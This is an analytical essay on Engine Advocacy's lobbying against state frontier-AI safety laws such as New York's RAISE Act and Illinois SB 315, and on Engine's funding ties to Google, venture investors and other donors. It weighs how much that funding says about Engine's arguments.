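Engine criticized New York's RAISE Act most strongly. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training their largest models, and it could also cover individual models that cost as little as $5 million. According to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, the original act required safety protocols, gave developers 72 hours to report serious incidents and banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk". In this respect it was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

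Engine had joined eight other signers in a letter opposing the bill. The letter, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, compared the bill to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident on the road. The comparison ignores the bill's high threshold, since the bill was concerned with catastrophes, and car makers are held responsible for dangerous designs. On 13 August 2025, Engine urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. It argued, as it had in 2024, that liability for users' behaviour would make developers less willing to offer their models, especially open ones.

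Hochul chose to rewrite the act instead. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards, and Engine had predicted that Hochul might do this. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups had been asking for a law closer to SB 53. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* describes Hochul's first draft as replacing the whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. The draft also dropped the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk.

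New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The industry had wanted 15 days, as in California. It lost on this point but won softer wording elsewhere, so that only more serious acts would be reportable and enforceable, the New York Law Journal (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes a law under which companies must show publicly that they have considered the risks, but can mostly choose their own methods.

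The American Innovators Network, another startup lobby, which Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had helped to launch, saw the result as a partial win. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, it thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised the needs of "Little Tech", but still complained about the growing patchwork of state laws. Engine had good reason to be satisfied with the outcome if it was concerned about liability for misuse, but less reason if it was concerned about any cost to large developers.

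### Illinois and the evidence so far

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the amended RAISE Act is "closely aligned" with SB 53. It argues that the template they share, though written for the largest developers, "should worry everyone else" because rules for the biggest models still affect the startups that build on them. Engine reached the same conclusion in 2024, when it attributed the harm to liability for misuse. That explanation does not fit laws that mainly require disclosure, and Engine no longer offers one. Developers could still pass compliance costs on to startups through higher prices, but Engine does not estimate those costs.

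The article also undercuts Engine's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. It calls inconsistency between states the central problem for startups, then treats the states' agreement on frontier models as another concern. Caleb Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that these states are more likely to create a de facto national standard than fifty conflicting ones. Engine's account supports this for the largest models, but much less for chatbots, where Engine counted close to 100 bills in 34 states.

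Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker has signed, follows the California and New York transparency rules and adds compulsory outside audits from 2028. The California committee had proposed audits for SB 53 starting in 2030, but the final law left them out. Audits cost money, and Engine could reasonably ask who will pay for them. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue could probably absorb the cost, and no developer has yet had to pay for a compulsory audit in Illinois because the requirement doesn't start until 2028.

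Engine offers little evidence that frontier-model laws have hurt startups. Its 2026 article appeared months after SB 53 took effect, but it does not name a model that a developer withheld, a price that rose or a startup that lost access because of these laws. As a sign of the laws' "widespread impact", Engine notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts. The endorsement shows that a large developer could accept the rules, and it might fit the suspicion that big companies welcome rules their smaller rivals would struggle with, but it is not evidence that startups have lost models or money.

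There is also some reason to expect the effect to be small. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier-AI rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A law requiring a safety framework adds less to a developer's costs if the developer already publishes one. However, this inference is based on what the laws require, not on measured effects on startups.

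The indirect effect on startups would be difficult to measure because developers usually release a model across the whole country, so there is no obvious group of American startups that the laws left untouched. Prices and startup funding also depend on other things, such as interest rates and the cost of chips. Both could worsen after January 2026 for those reasons, or improve less than they would have without SB 53. Better evidence would be a developer's internal records showing that it dropped plans to release an open model because of one of these laws. A survey could also ask startups whether a supplier had cut off access or raised its prices, and what reason it gave. Engine says it works with thousands of startups, so it is well placed to run one.

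## 2011 to 2026: Engine's ties to Google and other funders

Engine says its positions come from conversations with startups, which outsiders cannot easily check, so it matters who funds the organisation. The most detailed attack on its funding came in May 2018, before the debate over AI bills, when a watchdog group called the Campaign for Accountability accused Engine of serving Google while claiming to speak for startups. Evan Engstrom was executive director at the time. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy* first list Tummarello in that post in 2020.

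### The 2018 report

Campaign for Accountability's *The Lobbyist in the Garage* reports that in November 2011 a Bay Area writer emailed an engineer to say that Derek Slater, a policy manager at Google, was starting a new advocacy organisation called Engine Advocacy. The email included an invitation to a Google-sponsored kickoff party and asked guests to reply to another Google employee's work address. Slater then recruited members online. In The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google*, Engine said that Slater was never a founder and had no formal role, but acknowledged that he had helped the group get started.

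The Campaign for Accountability said two of Engine's three founders were former Google employees, while The Intercept said all three were. At least two of them, Joshua Mendelsohn and Joshua To, had left Google before Engine launched. The founders also ran a startup incubator, Hattery, which shared its office with Engine and paid the salary of Engine's political strategist. In 2013, Google bought Hattery and hired most of its staff, and Joshua To returned to Google. Engine said Google had never directly paid any Engine employees.

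By 2018 at least seven former Google employees and consultants sat on Engine's board of directors or advisory board. Engine and Google had also hired the same lobbying firm, the S-3 Group. Google had acknowledged funding Engine every year since 2013 without saying how much. Engine's two arms took in $4.4 million between 2013 and 2015, but neither named its donors, so outsiders could not tell what share came from Google.

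The report's best example of Engine's usefulness to Google is the fight over the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, which made it easier to hold websites liable for sex trafficking they knowingly facilitated. Google opposed the bill, drew heavy criticism and kept its opposition quiet. Engstrom testified against the bill in Congress, and Engine organised letters and built a website for opponents. A Google lobbyist then cited Engstrom's statements in a message to congressional staff. Rick Lane, a former lobbyist for 21st Century Fox who helped the bill's supporters, told The Intercept that a warning about harm to startups could sway lawmakers, whereas a warning about harm to Google would have little effect. Congress passed the bill anyway.

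The Campaign for Accountability concluded from this that Engine was "little more than a creation of" Google. Its documents show that Google staff helped to launch Engine, that Google gave it money and that the two often wanted the same laws. They do not show that Google told Engine what to say, or that Engine changed a position to please Google. Some of the evidence is thin. The report cites the fact that Google policy staff were among the first people to follow Engine on Twitter, and that Engstrom's former law firm had Google as a client, though Engine said he had never worked on a Google case. It also suggests, without evidence, that Google might use Engine to find startups worth buying.

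The complaint about antitrust was stronger, because startups' interests are most likely to differ from Google's on that issue. Engine had opposed the Comcast and Time Warner merger and written about Facebook's purchase of Instagram, but the Campaign for Accountability found nothing from Engine on Google's purchases of Waze and Nest, or on Google's market power.

### The replies from Google, Engine and Oracle

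Google said it was happy to support Engine, that Engine was independent, and that it disclosed its support on its own website. It contrasted this with the Campaign for Accountability, which would not list its corporate donors. According to The Intercept, the watchdog got major funding from Oracle, which was then in a long court fight with Google over Android. Engstrom called the watchdog's report an attempt to advance that dispute. An Oracle executive replied that the company had nothing to do with the report and had not known that Engine existed, but did not address whether Oracle funded the watchdog in general. Funding from a rival is a reason to ask what the report left out, but it does not change the contents of the launch emails.

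Engine's main evidence of its independence from Google was its position on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. In 2014 Engine endorsed Title II, the legal classification that would have given regulators the firmest power over broadband companies. Google was quieter, and the Internet Association, which lobbied for Google, would not back the change. The Campaign for Accountability had counted net neutrality as a cause that Engine and Google shared. Both accounts are partly right, since Engine and Google agreed on the goal but differed on how hard to push for it. The difference was mild because Google was not campaigning against what Engine wanted.

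Engine named other funders, including Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile, Sprint, Etsy, Bloomberg and the Koch and Knight foundations. This makes it less likely that Google alone controlled Engine, but it does little to address the broader worry about large technology companies, since Apple and Facebook are among the largest. Yelp, a persistent critic of Google, also came up as a funder, though its policy chief, Luther Lowe, said it was "technically" a member but had probably not given money in a while.

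### Engine's money since 2018

Google still funds Engine. The company's published 2025 list of groups receiving the "most substantial contributions" from its American policy team includes Engine Advocacy, again without an amount.

The list has hundreds of names, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the Federalist Society, so a place on it is weak evidence of control. But much of the opposition to SB 1047 did have a common donor. Six of the eight organisations that signed the August 2024 veto letter are on the list: Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Chamber of Progress, TechFreedom and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Brookings Institution is also on it, yet it published one of the most thorough defences of the bill, which Google opposed.

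Google changes the list often. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) found that the company removed 214 groups and added 101 in early 2025. Google said its choices depend on "where our contributions will have the most impact". A funder that works this way doesn't need to dictate positions, because it can find groups that already agree with it and help them reach a wider audience.

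Engine Advocacy, the lobbying arm, had revenue of $812,360 in 2024, nearly all of it from contributions, according to ProPublica. Revenue was down 41 percent from 2023, and the group spent about $163,000 more than it took in. The total shows no sign of a donor paying Engine extra to fight SB 1047, though a fall in other gifts could hide such a payment. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the only recent grant whose size Google has confirmed to the press was $75,000 to a domestic-violence charity. A gift of that size would have been about 9 percent of Engine Advocacy's 2024 contributions, but Google's actual gift could be much smaller or larger.

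Cause IQ's *Engine Foundation* lists grants to Engine's research foundation, the largest of which was $485,556 from Engine Advocacy, the lobbying arm. Public filings do not name Engine Advocacy's own donors. The research foundation also received $120,000 from the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship, and $10,000 from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. The research foundation's revenue in 2023 was $618,664.

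Another supporter is Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's philanthropic network. According to Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, the trust has backed Engine's briefings for congressional staff since 2017 and its research since 2020. That research produced the estimate that an average seed-stage startup has about $55,000 a month to spend, which makes it harder to argue that SB 1047 would cover ordinary startups directly.

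Some of the personal ties from 2018 have lasted, and others have ended or lack recent evidence.

| Tie reported in 2018 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Google funds Engine | Google's 2025 list includes Engine Advocacy |
| Former Google employees Josh Mendelsohn and Derek Parham are directors | Both were still directors in 2024, on a board of five |
| Marvin Ammori, a longtime Google consultant, is a director | The 2019 tax filing is the last to name him |
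| Engine and Google use the same lobbying firm | Disclosures from early 2016 |
| Engine is silent on antitrust cases against Google | Engine filed a brief in one in May 2025 |

Engine's board page still lists Ammori, so its website is not a reliable guide to who holds a post now. The tax filings also show that Michael Petricone, an executive at the Consumer Technology Association, has been a director of Engine since at least 2018. The 2018 critics said little about this tie.

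### The May 2025 filing in the Google search case

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. It later proposed a milder rule that, according to TechNet's *Legal Update AI and the Google Search Remedies Trial*, would require Google to notify the government before investing in or collaborating with any AI company, then wait at least 30 days.

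Engine joined a brief against this rule on 9 May 2025, along with the AI company Anthropic and the trade group TechNet. Godoy (2025) reported in *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* that Google owned a minority stake in Anthropic worth billions of dollars. TechNet and Engine are both on Google's 2025 list of funded groups.

Engine gave its reasons in *Caught in the crossfire of the competition cases*. It argued that startups often have to close a funding deal within weeks, and that an uncertain delay would kill lawful deals. It also feared that startups would lose the cheap cloud computing and startup programmes that Google offers. The reasons are plausible, since a month's wait can be serious for a company that is running out of cash. The article does not mention that Google funds Engine, which a reader would want to know when weighing an argument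 against restricting Google.

Engine also said Google's AI deals had nothing to do with the finding on search. The US Department of Justice (2025) disagreed, arguing that Google's position in search gave it an advantage in generative AI. It also argued that the notice rule would not threaten innovation. In September 2025, Mehta rejected the department's demand that Google sell its Chrome browser but required Google to share data, according to PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy*. Google appealed in January 2026.

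As with SB 1047, Engine argues here that a rule that binds only a very large company ends up hurting the startups that depend on that company. Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) includes similar arguments that social media laws in Texas and Florida would affect startups' plans for growth even though startups were exempt, that foreign taxes on large American technology companies would raise startups' costs, and that stricter merger rules would make it harder for startups to sell themselves. Someone who sincerely believed that startups depend on big companies would make all of these arguments, and so would someone paid to defend big companies. The report also covers plenty of work with little obvious value to Google, such as campaigns for child tax credits and for letting more people invest in young companies.

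### Venture capitalists and the American Innovators Network

Engine distinguishes itself from investors with portfolio companies, but some of those investors advise it. The advisory board on Engine's website includes Ron Conway, Brad Feld and Jason Mendelson of Foundry Group, Jeff Bussgang of Flybridge, John Lilly of Greylock and Hunter Walk of Homebrew. The page is undated and may be as outdated as the list of directors.

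Conway matters most here. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, describes him as one of Newsom's closest allies and biggest donors and says he apparently lobbied against the bill. Conway, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president later backed Leading the Future, a political network that planned to spend over $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network*. This means Engine is less removed from investors than its description of itself suggests, but it doesn't show that Conway was involved in Engine's letter or that he gives Engine money.

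Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator are much closer to the American Innovators Network, which they helped to launch, than to Engine. Its other founding partners were the companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. It called itself the first organisation to focus solely on small technology startups, although Engine already advocated for startups. Lowe, the former Yelp executive, spoke for Y Combinator at the launch and complained that "six or so huge companies" were dictating policy. By April 2026 the network had more than 30 partners, not including Engine (American Innovators Network, 2026).

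Engine and the network both opposed New York's RAISE Act. The network sent legislators a memo against it in June 2025, City & State New York (2025) reported, and Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) describes a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Engine also asked for a veto. A legislator can see at once which investors are behind the network's startups. Engine has no such investors to promote, but a legislator who wants to know who funds it has to check Google's website and several tax filings, and still won't find the amounts.

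### The same test for SB 1047's sponsors

It is unclear whether any supporter of SB 1047 brought up Engine's funding during the fight over the bill. Astral Codex Ten singled out the investors Conway, Reid Hoffman, Garry Tan and Andreessen Horowitz as opponents with a stake in the bill. It also repeated a complaint that *Fortune* had published Fei-Fei Li's attack on the bill without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had backed her startup.

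Opponents made the same kind of charge against the bill's sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, held equity in an AI company while his organisation lobbied for the bill. Critics called this a conflict of interest, and he gave up the equity, worth about $20 million. The criticism was fair, because he owned part of an AI company while lobbying for rules on AI, and giving up the equity was a good answer to it. Astral Codex Ten is too generous in treating this as proof that he is incorruptible and dismissing the critics as trolls. Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, which supported the bill, and giving up equity in another company did not address that tie.

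Another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, had its own reason to want the bill, because it had come up with CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The blog's author says somebody made a deal to put CalCompute and the safety rules into one bill. An organisation that gets its favourite proposal into a bill has an incentive to overlook problems in the rest of it, even if it makes no money from the bill.

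Donors on both sides deserve the same questions. A philanthropist who paid for AI safety lobbying out of fear of a catastrophe may have been badly wrong but would not have profited from SB 1047 becoming law, whereas Google might have saved money if the bill failed. Google's funding is therefore a better reason for suspicion, though ideological donors can also choose which arguments the public hears.

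### What funding can show about an argument

Engine's agreement with Google is weak evidence that Google controls it, because startups and Google often want the same thing. In an invented example, a group under Google's control would take Google's side on nine bills out of ten, and an independent startup group would do so on six. Someone who began with an even chance that Engine was under Google's control should raise it to only 60 percent after seeing them agree on one bill. A clear break would be stronger evidence, lowering the chance from 50 to 20 percent, because the controlled group would break with Google on one bill in ten and the independent group on four. Even a long list of agreements adds little if they all come from the same belief, for example that liability is bad for small companies.

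SB 1047 was a particularly poor test of Google's influence on Engine. Both Google and Andreessen Horowitz, which presents itself as the champion of startups against companies like Google, opposed the bill. Engine would probably have opposed it with either kind of funder. A better test would be a bill that clearly helped startups at Google's expense, such as one giving them cheaper access to Google's platforms.

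Funding also matters less when readers can check a claim. Anyone can test Lindfors's warning about cheaper computing against the bill's text and the price of chips, and the result would be the same whether Google had paid for the whole letter or none of it. Funding matters more when Engine reports what founders fear or chooses which founders to quote. Engine could have picked founders who agreed with its donors without writing anything false, and readers would be unable to tell.
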